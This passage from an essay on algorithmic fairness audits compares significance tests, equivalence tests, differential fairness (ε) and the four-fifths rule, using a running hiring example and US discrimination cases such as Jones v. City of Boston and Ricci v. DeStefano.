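people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size τ if there is one. To detect the hiring system's gap with U set to zero, the auditor needs about 605 applicants per group. If the auditor tolerates a gap of 0.05 and wants to show that this system exceeds it, the number rises to about 4,300. Error rates can need more data still. In an income example that Singh and colleagues work through, an audit of true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as an audit of positive rates.

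The formula requires values for τ and U, so an auditor who plans the audit properly has to decide how large a gap matters before collecting data. Singh and colleagues suggest U could come from whatever the system replaces, such as a hospital's existing standard of care. That is reasonable if the auditor wants to know whether the new system has made things worse, but it also accepts any disparity in the old practice.

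Sample size can also be manipulated. An employer who wants to avoid a finding of discrimination can supply a few months of records instead of several years.

### What the auditor still has to choose

The cutoff that the paper calls "no longer arbitrary" depends on the significance level. A gap between rates of 50% and 42% becomes significant at about 210 applicants per group if the level is 10%, about 300 if it is 5%, and about 510 if it is 1%.

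The significance level has one advantage over a tolerance, which is that it has a clear meaning. It is the rate of false alarms among systems with equal true rates, so an auditor can weigh the harm of a false accusation against the harm of missing a real disparity. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos complain that tolerances rarely have a logical interpretation, and that complaint does not apply to the significance level. But the significance level can't determine how much inequality group B should have to accept, because it only describes the auditor's mistakes.

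Testing many groups also raises the risk of false findings. The COMPAS data have six categories of race, three age bands and two sexes, which makes 36 combinations. If the true rates were equal everywhere, 36 tests at the 5% level could still produce nearly two false findings on average. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The size-adaptive method doesn't make this correction. With 500 applicants per group, the hiring system's gap has a p-value (the chance of a gap at least that large if the true rates are equal) of about 0.011. After the correction, that is significant if the auditor runs four tests but not five. Whether group B has suffered a disparity would then depend on how many other groups the auditor tested.

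The prior matters mainly in the smallest groups, which are also the ones that need the Bayesian test. For the group of two, replacing the flat prior with one based heavily on the training data moved the top of the range from 0.488 to 0.000, the borderline for a finding of discrimination. For a group of 210, the choice of prior made almost no difference.

The method switches from one test to the other at 30, which is a rule of thumb, but the exact number made little difference on the income data. Across all groups and splits, any switch point from 20 to 1,000 gave between 1,096 and 1,098 violations, compared with 1,159 for a switch at 1. The paper also acknowledges that an auditor could pick whichever fairness metric gives the most convenient answer. It says auditors should report every metric they tested and should not use the results as "standalone justifications for deployment".

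### Two or three standard deviations

The 5% significance level is a convention. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended it in 1925 as a convenient limit, and it spread through the sciences and into American courts.

In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how a Texas county had chosen its grand juries. A random draw from the population would have produced about 688 Mexican-American jurors, but there were only 339. The Court noted in a footnote that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. The number of standard deviations serves the same purpose as z. The difference was about 29 standard deviations, so the Court did not need to choose between two and three. Later that year, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, it applied the same measure to the hiring of teachers.

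The choice between two and three standard deviations matters in closer cases. Chance produces a difference of more than two standard deviations about 4.6% of the time, and of more than three about 0.3% of the time. The hiring system's gap passes two standard deviations at about 310 applicants per group and three at about 700. Between those sizes, a cutoff of "two or three" is ambiguous because the gap passes one but not the other. A federal appeals court considered a difference at the lower end of the range in *Hanson Joseph Boykins v. Ross Maggio, Jr., Warden, Louisiana State Penitentiary* (1983). It calculated that random selection would have put 27 Black people among 192 jurors. The actual number was 17, a difference the court calculated as two standard deviations.

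### Significance against the four-fifths rule

The fullest judicial defence of significance tests is *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Massachusetts. The Boston Police Department tested officers' and cadets' hair for drugs every year. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine (1.3%), compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white officers and cadets (0.3%). Ten Black plaintiffs, most of whom had lost their jobs, argued that the test gave false positives for hair types common among Black people.

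Over all eight years combined, the difference was more than seven standard deviations. The results for single years were less clear, and two of them show how much the result can depend on the formula. The fourth column below gives the court's figures, and the last two give the results of two textbook formulas for the same counts. To estimate chance variation, one formula assumes that both groups share a single rate, while the other, the Wald formula, uses a separate rate for each group.

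| Year | Black, positive | White, positive | Court's figure | Shared rate | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 6 of 529 | 3 of 1,260 | 2.01 | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| 2006 | 5 of 522 | 2 of 1,289 | 1.95 | 2.49 | 1.82 |

A difference is usually called significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. By the court's figures, the difference is significant in 2003 but not in 2006. Both years are significant if the standard error is calculated from a rate shared by the two groups, and neither is with the Wald formula. Simple formulas like these are unreliable when so few people test positive. For the hiring system with 1,000 applicants per group, the two formulas agree (both give 3.6). But disputes often concern rare outcomes, where the choice of test can decide the verdict. The result can also depend on how many years of data are combined. The court noted that plaintiffs who had tested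 positive in a year without a significant difference might need to combine several years to sustain their claims.

The police department did not dispute most of this. It argued that a disparity should also have to be large, as measured by the four-fifths rule (an impact ratio below 0.8). Tests were negative for cocaine 98.7% of the time for Black officers and cadets and 99.7% of the time for white ones, so the ratio of the pass rates was 0.99. The lower court agreed with the department, but the appeals court disagreed and gave a hypothetical example. Suppose a police force with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers adopts a policy that causes 90 Black officers and no white officers to lose their jobs. Since 82% of the Black officers and all of the white officers keep their jobs, the impact ratio is 0.82 and the policy satisfies the four-fifths rule.

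The court saw some merit in requiring a disparity to be large. It gave the example of a coin that lands on tails 50.1% of the time in a million flips, which is statistically significant but makes no practical difference. Its main objection was that nobody could say how large the disparity must be. Statisticians have no accepted measure of practical importance, and a "know-it-when-you-see-it" standard would leave employers and juries guessing. Statisticians do have an accepted threshold for chance, and most federal courts have settled on 5%. But the court adopted that figure only because the department had not challenged it, "without ruling on its general applicability".

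This is a good argument for predictability, which matters a great deal in law. It does not show that significance measures unfairness, and the court did not need it to, because a significant disparity is only the first step in the case. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the plaintiffs can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve as well with less disparity. When the same dispute returned in 2016, the First Circuit described these as the second and third steps of a three-step inquiry, and said the 2014 ruling had settled only the first.

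The court also expected the need for large samples to filter out small disparities, because such samples "are often unavailable". That may have been true of most employers, but a company that screens millions of applicants by computer has enough data to make a trivial gap statistically significant. If its audit ends with the significance test, there is no second or third step to separate trivial gaps from serious ones.

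### Making the system prove that its gap is small

A significance test can count against a system but never in its favour, because a non-significant result may mean either that the gap is tiny or that the sample is too small. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) makes this criticism of the tests that auditors use on insurers and lenders, and proposes equivalence tests instead. Drug regulators have used these tests since the 1980s to check that one version of a medicine acts enough like another.

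An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The auditor assumes that the gap is at least as large as a tolerance δ, fixed in advance, and passes the system only if the data rule this out. This takes two tests, one for a gap of δ or more in each group's favour. If each uses the 5% level, the system passes exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −δ and δ. Huang and Hooker fail a system if the interval lies wholly outside that range. If the interval crosses either limit, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

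The results for the hiring system, again with rates of 50% and 42%, look like this:

| Applicants per group | 90% interval for the gap | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.036 to 0.196 | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| 1,000 | 0.043 to 0.117 | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| 10,000 | 0.068 to 0.092 | Fail | Pass |

The system in the bottom row has a z of 11.4, so it fails any ordinary significance test, but it passes the equivalence test at a tolerance of 0.10. Both results can be correct because the gap is certainly real and almost certainly smaller than 0.10. An equivalence test therefore deals with the problem that large samples cause. More data narrows the interval, which makes a system more likely to pass if its gap is within the tolerance and more likely to fail if it is not.

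An employer with few records is likely to escape a finding under a significance test but cannot pass an equivalence test. Huang and Hooker think the burden of proof belongs on the firm because it controls the system. This disadvantages small firms and small groups. Even if the two measured rates were exactly equal at about 50%, an employer would need roughly 540 applicants per group to pass at a tolerance of 0.05, and many will never have that many.

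The equivalence test does not determine δ, so the auditor has to choose it. With 10,000 applicants per group, the system passes or fails depending on whether the auditor sets δ at 0.10 or 0.05.

### Where the tolerances came from

Huang and Hooker applied their test to the prices that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted in 923 ZIP codes for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record. After adjusting for a state measure of risk and for whether the address was in Chicago, they found that every insurer charged more in ZIP codes where most residents were not white, by $34 to $158 a year. All 34 insurers failed the test, which required both a price gap of less than 5% of the average premium (about $18.51) and a ratio of prices within the band defined by 0.80.

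The result depended on the 5% tolerance. Judging from the intervals that Huang and Hooker report, 17 of the 34 insurers would have passed if the ratio had been the only requirement. The 5% figure comes from a draft Colorado regulation on life insurance, and the 0.80 comes from the ratio used in employment law. Huang and Hooker don't claim to have justified either number. They say the tolerances would be better justified if they were based on consumers' welfare and tied to what the excess premiums cost people. The study is also limited because it compares neighbourhoods rather than individuals, and the insurance industry disputes its measure of risk.

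The same study shows how much the choice of test can matter. Huang and Hooker tested whether the insurers' use of local risk was partly a proxy for race. The usual formula for chance error gave no significant result for any of the 34 insurers. They argue that this formula is wrong for software that always quotes the same price for the same customer, and their corrected version gave a significant result for all 34. They then counted only effects of at least 10%, a threshold they describe as a researcher's judgement, and 16 insurers remained.

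A company that audits itself also has to decide how large a difference between groups to tolerate. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, report on software that their firm, Anterior, sells to American health insurers. Before an insurer agrees to pay for a treatment, it checks that the treatment is medically necessary, and the software either recommends approval or passes the case to a human. Groups can differ in what care they need, so Selvaraj and colleagues compared error rates instead of approval rates. They used 7,166 cases that a nurse had also reviewed, and counted an error whenever the software disagreed with the nurse.

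Selvaraj and colleagues set the tolerance at five percentage points in either direction and required the 95% interval for the difference in error rates to lie inside it. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, with an interval for the difference from −1.74 to 0.65 points, so the software met the requirement for sex. It also met it for age and for type of insurance, which they used as a proxy for income. Only 920 cases recorded the patient's race. After adjustment for the insurers' different guidelines, the intervals for race extended past or almost to both limits of the tolerance, and they called the result inconclusive. A significance test alone would have shown no significant difference by race, which a reader could easily have mistaken for evidence that the error rates were similar.

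Selvaraj and colleagues chose five points because it is the "smallest difference considered material in a prior authorization workflow". They do not say who considers it material, or what happens to patients when the difference is four points or six. Five points is a lot when error rates are about 6%. With enough data, the software would pass even if one group had an error rate of 6% and another almost 11%. They also describe differences of up to one point as normal operational variation, which might have been a reason to choose a much narrower band. Their error rate combines wrong approvals with needless referrals to a human. If one group got most of the wrong approvals and another most of the needless referrals, their error rates could match even though only the second group waited longer for treatment.

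Selvaraj and colleagues published the intervals, so readers can apply their own tolerances. With a tolerance of two points, the software still passes on sex and age, but the result for type of insurance, with an interval from −2.55 to 2.83, becomes inconclusive. With a tolerance of one point, nothing passes. With a tolerance of six points, all the adjusted results for race would fit inside the band, so a finding that the researchers rightly called inconclusive would have become a pass.

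## The case for differential fairness, a sliding scale

An equivalence test needs a tolerance that somebody has to justify. An auditor could avoid this by reporting the disparity on a scale, without declaring the system fair or unfair. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure for this purpose, called differential fairness. It adapts the four-fifths rule by dropping the fixed 80% cutoff and extending the rule to every outcome and to intersectional groups such as Black women.

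### How the measure works

Consider every outcome the system can produce and every pair of groups that the protected characteristics define in combination. The system is ε-differentially fair if, for each outcome y and each pair of groups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ≤ e^ε,

where e is about 2.718. If every group has the same chance of every outcome, all the ratios are 1 and ε is 0. Otherwise, the smallest ε that satisfies the inequality is the natural logarithm (ln) of the largest ratio.

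The hiring system has two outcomes, shortlisting and rejection. For shortlisting, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.42 = 1.19, and its logarithm is 0.174. For rejection, the ratio is 0.58 / 0.50 = 1.16, and its logarithm is 0.148. The system's ε is the larger logarithm, 0.174. An impact ratio of 0.8 corresponds to −ln 0.8, or 0.223.

The formula comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing results from personal data. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so the result reveals little about that person. Pufferfish, a later generalisation, lets the designer choose which facts to hide, and Foulds and colleagues chose the protected characteristics. A differentially private algorithm has to add random noise, but a hiring system with fixed rules can still satisfy differential fairness because the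 definition also counts the randomness in who applies.

### What ε guarantees

Differential fairness is a good answer to the complaint that tolerances lack a logical interpretation, because ε has one. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023) call this "operational significance" in *Differential Fairness*, meaning that ε limits particular harms.

Differential fairness protects privacy by limiting how much an outcome can reveal about a person's group. If an outsider knows that half the applicants come from each group and then learns that someone made the shortlist, the odds that this person belongs to A rather than B rise from 1 to 1.19, or from a 50% probability to 54%. In general, learning an outcome can multiply or divide those odds by at most e^ε. So ε measures how far a system is from exact demographic parity, under which outcomes are independent of group.

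Differential fairness also limits economic differences between groups. If every outcome has a value of zero or more, one group's average benefit can be at most e^ε times another's. In an example from Foulds and colleagues, a loan process with an ε of ln 3 could award white men three times the expected benefit of white women. The limit may not hold if some values are negative. If an interview is worth 1 to an applicant and a rejection is worth −1, the average is 0 in group A and −0.16 in group B, and multiplying 0 by any factor cannot give −0.16.

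Both guarantees assume that the system's output is the final decision. Islam and colleagues say the guarantees fail when a judge sees a defendant's file as well as a risk score and departs from the score. Similarly, a low ε for the shortlist does not limit the disparity in job offers if a recruiter decides who gets them.

A limit on ε for narrow groups also protects the broader groups that contain them. The shortlisting rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. The ratio between women and men therefore cannot exceed the largest ratio between the narrow groups. But a limit for broad groups does not necessarily protect the narrow groups within them. Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, quote an example in which a system accepts only Black men and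 white women. If the four combinations are equally common, ε is 0 for sex and 0 for race, but infinite for the combinations.

Differential fairness also gives small groups full weight, whereas a rival measure, subgroup fairness, multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. Foulds and colleagues imagine a system that gives a good outcome to 80% of the majority and 10% of a minority. The system's ε is 2.08 however small the minority is. Under subgroup fairness, the same disparity measures only 0.007 if the minority makes up 1% of the population.

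Because ε is a logarithm, it is also easy to use for decisions made in sequence. The three hiring stages described earlier have ε values of 0.174, 0.161 and 0.159, which add up to the ε of the whole process, 0.494. An employer who wanted to limit the disparity in job offers could set a total ε and divide it among the stages.

### A cost instead of a verdict

The argument about cutoffs concerns using a number to call a system "fair", and people who use differential fairness can reply that they never do this. They call ε the system's "fairness cost". They can report an ε of 0.174, explain that one group is up to 1.19 times as likely as another to get some outcome, and let others judge whether that is fair.

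A sliding scale works well for comparisons. An employer choosing between two systems can prefer the one with the lower ε, and a developer can check whether a new version is worse than the last. One such comparison is bias amplification, which Foulds and colleagues define as the system's ε minus the ε of the data it learned from. In the hiring example, 50% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified. If the data record this correctly, their ε is 0.223. The system's ε is 0.174, so bias amplification is −0.049, which means the system slightly narrows the disparity in the data.

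But requiring a system not to amplify bias also sets a cutoff, which is whatever disparity existed in past practice. If an employer's managers used to shortlist 50% of group A and 10% of group B, a system that copied them would show no amplification. Foulds and colleagues describe bias amplification as the more politically conservative of their measures because it does not try to correct unfairness in the data.

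An auditor can report any other measure without a verdict too. Foulds and Pan describe the "p% rule", which reports the impact ratio without the 80% cutoff. The case for ε in particular therefore rests on its guarantees. Leaving out the verdict helps only until somebody has to act on the number.

### The targets in the experiments

Training a system to be fairer usually requires a target. Foulds and colleagues add a penalty to the usual measure of error:

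penalty = λ × max(0, ε − ε₁).

The penalty disappears once ε falls to the target ε₁, and λ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy. They tried three targets: zero (parity), the ε of the data (the status quo), and 0.2231, which they chose to protect the four-fifths rule. Although they had replaced that rule's fixed cutoff with a scale, they still used the cutoff to choose a target between parity and the status quo.

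They tested the method on the COMPAS data and on census data, where the task was to predict income. The table gives accuracy and two values of ε, one calculated from the system's probabilities and the other from its yes-or-no predictions. Training uses the probabilities because they change smoothly.

| Data | Target ε₁ | Accuracy | ε from probabilities | ε from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
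| Census | No penalty | 83.9% | 1.646 | 2.115 |
| Census | ε of the data | 83.9% | 1.629 | 2.034 |
| Census | 0.2231 | 82.3% | 0.379 | 1.676 |
| Census | 0 | 81.1% | 0.428 | 1.602 |
| COMPAS | No penalty | 70.0% | 0.773 | 0.897 |
| COMPAS | ε of the data | 69.2% | 0.410 | 0.884 |
| COMPAS | 0.2231 | 68.4% | 0.281 | 0.671 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 68.6% | 0.180 | 0.207 |

The penalty reduced ε a great deal and lowered accuracy modestly. However, the systems with a target of 0.2231 stayed above it on both datasets. On the census data, an ε of 1.676 means that one group was still more than five times as likely as another to get some prediction. Only the COMPAS system with a target of zero fell below the four-fifths value. The gap between the last two columns is also a problem for a scale whose values are supposed to be clear on their own, since the same system can have an ε of 0.379 or 1.676.

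A target of zero needs no tolerance, but somebody still has to choose λ. Foulds and Pan say they usually search for the fairest settings that keep accuracy within some limit, "say 95%" of the original. The hiring system makes 200 mistakes in 2,000 decisions, so its accuracy is 90%, and 95% of that is 85.5%, which allows 90 more mistakes. The employer could reach parity by shortlisting 80 more people from group B, which would add at most 80 mistakes, even if none of them were qualified. The fairest setting within the limit therefore has an ε of 0. A limit of 99% allows only 18 more mistakes, and in the same worst case ε would fall only to 0.13. This method replaces a cutoff for disparity with a cutoff for accuracy, which needs just as much justification. Foulds and Pan do tie the choice to context, and would accept a substantial loss of accuracy given strong evidence that most of the disparity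 is unfair.

### When rejections count too

The four-fifths rule compares favourable outcomes only. Differential fairness also compares unfavourable ones, which can change the result completely.

| Shortlisted from A and B | Impact ratio | Ratio of rejection rates | ε | Fewer places for B, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 42% | 0.84 | 1.16 | 0.174 | 80 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.223 | 100 |
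| 50% and 25% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.693 | 250 |
| 99% and 98% | 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.693 | 10 |
| 10% and 2% | 0.20 | 1.09 | 1.609 | 80 |

Group A is twice as likely as group B to get an interview when their rates are 50% and 25%, and group B is twice as likely as group A to be turned away when the rates are 99% and 98%. Both systems have an ε of 0.693, although group B loses 250 places under the first and 10 under the second. An employer who chose the system with the lower ε would prefer rates of 50% and 40% to rates of 99% and 98%. The economic guarantee does not prevent this, because it limits only the ratio between two groups' benefits, not how much anybody loses.

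Counting rejections is sometimes clearly right. In the Boston drug-testing case, the ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, but positive results were 4.7 times as common among Black officers and cadets as among white ones. That gives an ε of 1.55, and people lost their jobs over those results. But if a shop offered a discount to 99.99% of one group and 99.98% of another, ε would be 0.693 because of a difference of one customer in 10,000. The auditor also has to know how bad the rarer outcome is, which the ratio doesn't measure.

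An ε of 0.223 therefore matches the four-fifths rule only if the favourable outcome alone counts, as Foulds and colleagues note in their appendix. If the hiring system shortlisted 900 people from group A, the four-fifths rule would require at least 720 from group B, but an ε of 0.223 would require at least 875. In their own example, a university admits 78.0% of one gender and 82.6% of the other, so it passes the four-fifths rule with an impact ratio of 0.94. But it refuses 22.0% and 17.4%, which makes ε 0.233, slightly above the 0.223 that is supposed to represent the rule.

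Some later papers drop the comparison of unfavourable outcomes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes only the favourable outcome and also limits the logarithm to ln(1 + ε) instead of ε, while *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) keeps every outcome. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos simplify the measure to one minus the impact ratio. For the hiring system, the original definition gives 0.174, the version with ln(1 + ε) gives 0.190, and the simplification gives 0.16. For rates of 99% and 98%, the original gives 0.693 and the other two give about 0.01. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos's objection to cutoffs still applies to their simplified measure, but a cutoff of 0.2 on "differential fairness" means little unless the auditor says which version it applies to.

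The scale also leaves open which base measure to use. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) reports that Morina and colleagues have extended differential fairness to equalized odds and other definitions. The hiring system has equal error rates in both groups, so its ε under equalized odds is 0.

### The choice of ε in privacy

Differential fairness cannot take an acceptable ε from differential privacy, because privacy researchers have no agreed way of choosing one. They often recommend values of about 1 or less, while the US Census Bureau used a total of 19.61 for the redistricting data from the 2020 census. In the basic formula, that would allow a ratio of about 300 million. The Bureau used a modified guarantee, and the figure is a worst case across a huge set of statistics, so it does not describe a typical person's risk. Still, values this far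 apart show that the formula alone has not produced a standard.

The values used in privacy would not make sense in hiring either. An ε of 1 is strict by privacy standards, but it would let an employer who shortlisted 50% of group A shortlist as little as 18% of group B. The shared formula is no reason to accept the same ε in both fields, because in privacy ε limits how much one person's record can affect a published result, while in hiring it limits how much more likely one group is to get an interview.

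### Small groups and the probabilistic version

Because ε depends on the most extreme ratio between any two groups, a few people can determine it. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) reports that the smallest group in the census data had 9,216 people when the data were divided by gender alone, 963 with nationality added, and 5 with race added as well.

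Suppose 20 people from a group D also apply to the employer, and the system rejects them all. The ratio of A's shortlisting rate to D's is then infinite, and so is ε. The usual remedy is to add a small number α to the count of each outcome in each group, but the estimate then depends heavily on α, even though the data are the same. If α is 1, D's estimated shortlisting rate is 1/22, the ratio is 11 and ε is about 2.4. If α is 0.1, the rate is 0.1/20.2, the ratio is 101 and ε is about 4.6.

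The remedy can also hide discrimination. If nobody from D is in the data, its estimated rate is 50%, the same as A's, and D has no effect on ε even if the system would reject every member. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, warn that an auditor can miss the worst-treated group in this way. The Bayesian paper partly addresses this by letting data on women inform the estimate for Black women, for example, and by reporting a range for ε instead of a single value. Foulds and colleagues also recommend combining only two or three characteristics, which often produces 4 to 32 groups.

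Molina and Loiseau consider cases with many more groups (ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024) and doubt that guaranteeing fairness for every one is useful. They suggest that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in 1,000 is fair to an extent, and that it might be possible to compensate that person. In their version, the auditor draws a prediction at random, then draws two groups in proportion to their share of the people who received it. The auditor then takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' chances of receiving that prediction. A system is (ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair if the absolute value of this logarithm exceeds ε with a probability of at most δ.

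To explain what δ means, they compare each group with the whole population instead of with another group. At most a share δ of people should then expect to face a disparity greater than ε. The system rejects 54.5% of all 2,020 applicants and 100% of group D, so the 20 people in D face a disparity of 0.61. Everyone else's is below 0.1. Since D makes up just under 1% of the applicants, the system passes with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.01, even though it rejects everyone in D. The calculation also leaves out D's infinite disparity in shortlisting, because nobody from D was shortlisted and so nobody can be drawn with that outcome.

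Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that the original definition applies equality consistently to every group, while the probabilistic version permits severe discrimination as long as it affects few enough people. The probabilistic version also requires the auditor to justify a second cutoff, δ. The employer's system would fail if δ were 0.005 instead of 0.01.

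## The case for a conventional line such as the four-fifths rule

Someone has to choose Molina and Loiseau's δ, just as someone has to choose a tolerance or a significance level. People who favour a convention accept this and want a public body to choose the number once and apply it to everybody, as legislatures do with speed limits and the voting age. A person's judgement doesn't suddenly change at eighteen, but a country still does better with one fixed voting age than with officials who assess each voter's maturity.

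The best-known convention of this kind in fairness is the four-fifths rule. US enforcement agencies treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a selection procedure substantially disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. The hiring system passes with a ratio of 0.84.

The rule is easy to apply, since it takes three divisions and no statistician. Employers can also predict its result. If equal numbers of people apply from groups A and B, an employer who plans to shortlist 500 from group A knows that 400 from group B will be enough. Because the line is the same for every employer, nobody can pick a tolerance after seeing the results, or a stricter one for a firm they dislike. This answers part of the complaint by Krasanakis and Papadopoulos that the usual criteria are ad hoc, since a public line that existed before the case came up is not ad hoc in the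 ordinary sense.

But the line could have been somewhere else, and wherever it is, it favours somebody. If the employer shortlists 500 people from group A, a line at 0.7 requires 350 places for group B and a line at 0.9 requires 450. The choice is therefore unlike choosing which side of the road to drive on, which a country could settle by tossing a coin because both sides work equally well.

A convention is easier to defend if it only picks out cases for closer study. Mistakes then do less harm, because a system on the wrong side of the line is investigated rather than ruled discriminatory. The line has to pick out a manageable number of cases, most of which are worth investigating, and it can do that without marking the point where unfairness begins. The agencies that adopted the four-fifths rule did so for this limited purpose.

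### The rule in the 1978 Guidelines

The four-fifths rule appears in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. They included the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) reprints the paragraph that states the rule. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will "generally" regard this as evidence of adverse impact, and if it is higher, they generally will not. The rest of the paragraph lists exceptions in both directions.

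A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The hiring system could fall under this exception because its gap is statistically significant (z is about 3.6), but an investigator would have to decide whether 80 fewer places for group B matter in practice. Another exception covers employers who discourage a group from applying. Such an employer might still have a high ratio among the few members of the group who applied.

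Conversely, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. Suppose an employer shortlists five of ten applicants from group A and three of ten from group B. The ratio is 0.6, but one more place for B would raise it to 0.8. The exception is necessary because the ratio alone is unreliable in small samples. If every applicant had the same 46% chance of being selected and 50 people from each group applied, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 30% of the time. When the numbers are too small, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure used elsewhere. They may also excuse a low ratio if special recruiting has brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

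The paragraph also allows the agencies to infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep records, if a group is under-represented in the job compared with the labour market. An employer therefore can't count on escaping scrutiny by keeping no data, as it could if the agencies relied on a significance test alone.

In 1979 the agencies published official answers to questions about the Guidelines. They wrote that the four-fifths rule is "not intended as a legal definition" and is a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. In their example, the hiring rates are 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indian applicants. The ratios of the last three rates to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians, because a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes. In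 the next answer, the agencies add that deciding on adverse impact is "not purely arithmetic".

The rule's scope is narrow too. The Guidelines cover selection by race, sex and ethnic group, but not by age or disability, and they don't treat recruitment as a selection procedure.

### How the number became 0.8

Watkins and Chen trace the rule to guidelines that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They could not find any official written reason for choosing 80%. The best account they found is a recollection of the drafters' meeting, printed decades later in a handbook for employers. According to that account, the drafters wanted a statistical test as the first step, but the staff who would have to enforce the guidelines could not run one. The drafters compromised by putting the 80% test first, so staff would not need to test for significance if an employer passed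 it. The number was also a compromise, between one camp that wanted 70% and another that wanted 90%.

A federal office that supervised government contractors adopted the rule in a 1974 memo as a trigger for further scrutiny. By 1978 the EEOC had a practical reason to want such a trigger. Its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, said in an interview that year that it needed to sort through an estimated load of up to 80,000 investigations a year and give priority to cases with the most money at stake for victims.

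This history gives no evidence that a ratio of 0.79 is unfair or that 0.81 is fair. If the camps had wanted 60% and 90%, the same method would have produced 75%. Still, compromise is a respectable way to settle a number when opposing sides each have a case and neither can prove it, and legislatures set tax rates this way. The larger weakness is that nobody seems to have recorded why one camp wanted 70% and the other 90%. Without those reasons, a regulator today can't check whether they still hold, or whether they ever applied to software that screens a million people.

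One of the drafters' reasons for the four-fifths rule no longer applies. Staff who could not run a significance test in 1972 could now run one on a phone. Courts have come to prefer such tests, and Watkins and Chen report that the successor to the federal contractor office no longer mentions the rule in its compliance manual.

The argument for sorting cases by the size of the gap has, if anything, become stronger. Very large samples make even trivial gaps statistically significant, so an agency that investigated every significant gap would waste much of its time on trivial ones at large firms. Under the four-fifths rule, it would leave those firms alone. An agency with limited staff needs some measure of the gap's size, whether or not it uses 0.8 as the cutoff.

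### What a finding of disparate impact requires

Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a power company required a high-school diploma or a pass on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. A disparate impact case has three steps, as the dispute over the Boston drug tests showed, and an impact ratio is relevant to only part of the first.

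Before anyone can calculate a ratio, the parties have to agree on whom to compare. Watkins and Chen give the example of women applying to be firefighters in Brooklyn, where the comparison group could be residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Courts have rejected claims over this choice alone. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were not white, while most people in the company's other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough and that the workers had to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity.

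That requirement matters when an employer hires in stages. In the three-stage process described earlier, the ratio for the whole process was 0.61, although every stage had a ratio of at least 0.84. The Guidelines sensibly start with the whole process. If it shows adverse impact, the employer has to find out which stage is responsible. In court, the plaintiff must usually identify the stage, unless the stages cannot be separated for analysis.

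At the second step, the employer in the running example could make a good case that its system is job-related, because 90% of the people it shortlists from group A (450 of 500) and 86% of those from group B (360 of 420) are qualified.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that a low impact ratio does not by itself make an employer liable. On New Haven's exam for promotion to fire captain, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results, and the firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court agreed that the ratio was well below the 80% standard but called it only a threshold showing. The city would have been liable only if the exam was not job-related or if the city had refused an equally valid alternative. Since the city had no strong evidence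 of either, discarding the results was unlawful discrimination.

A high ratio doesn't rule out disparate impact either. Watkins and Chen cite a 2021 case in which a federal court held that satisfying the four-fifths rule was not a sufficient defence. They conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. They worry that companies will treat a pass as proof of compliance, which has become more tempting as fairness software has labelled the ratio "disparate impact". Such a company can raise its ratio to 0.80 without checking whether its selection method predicts who can do the job.

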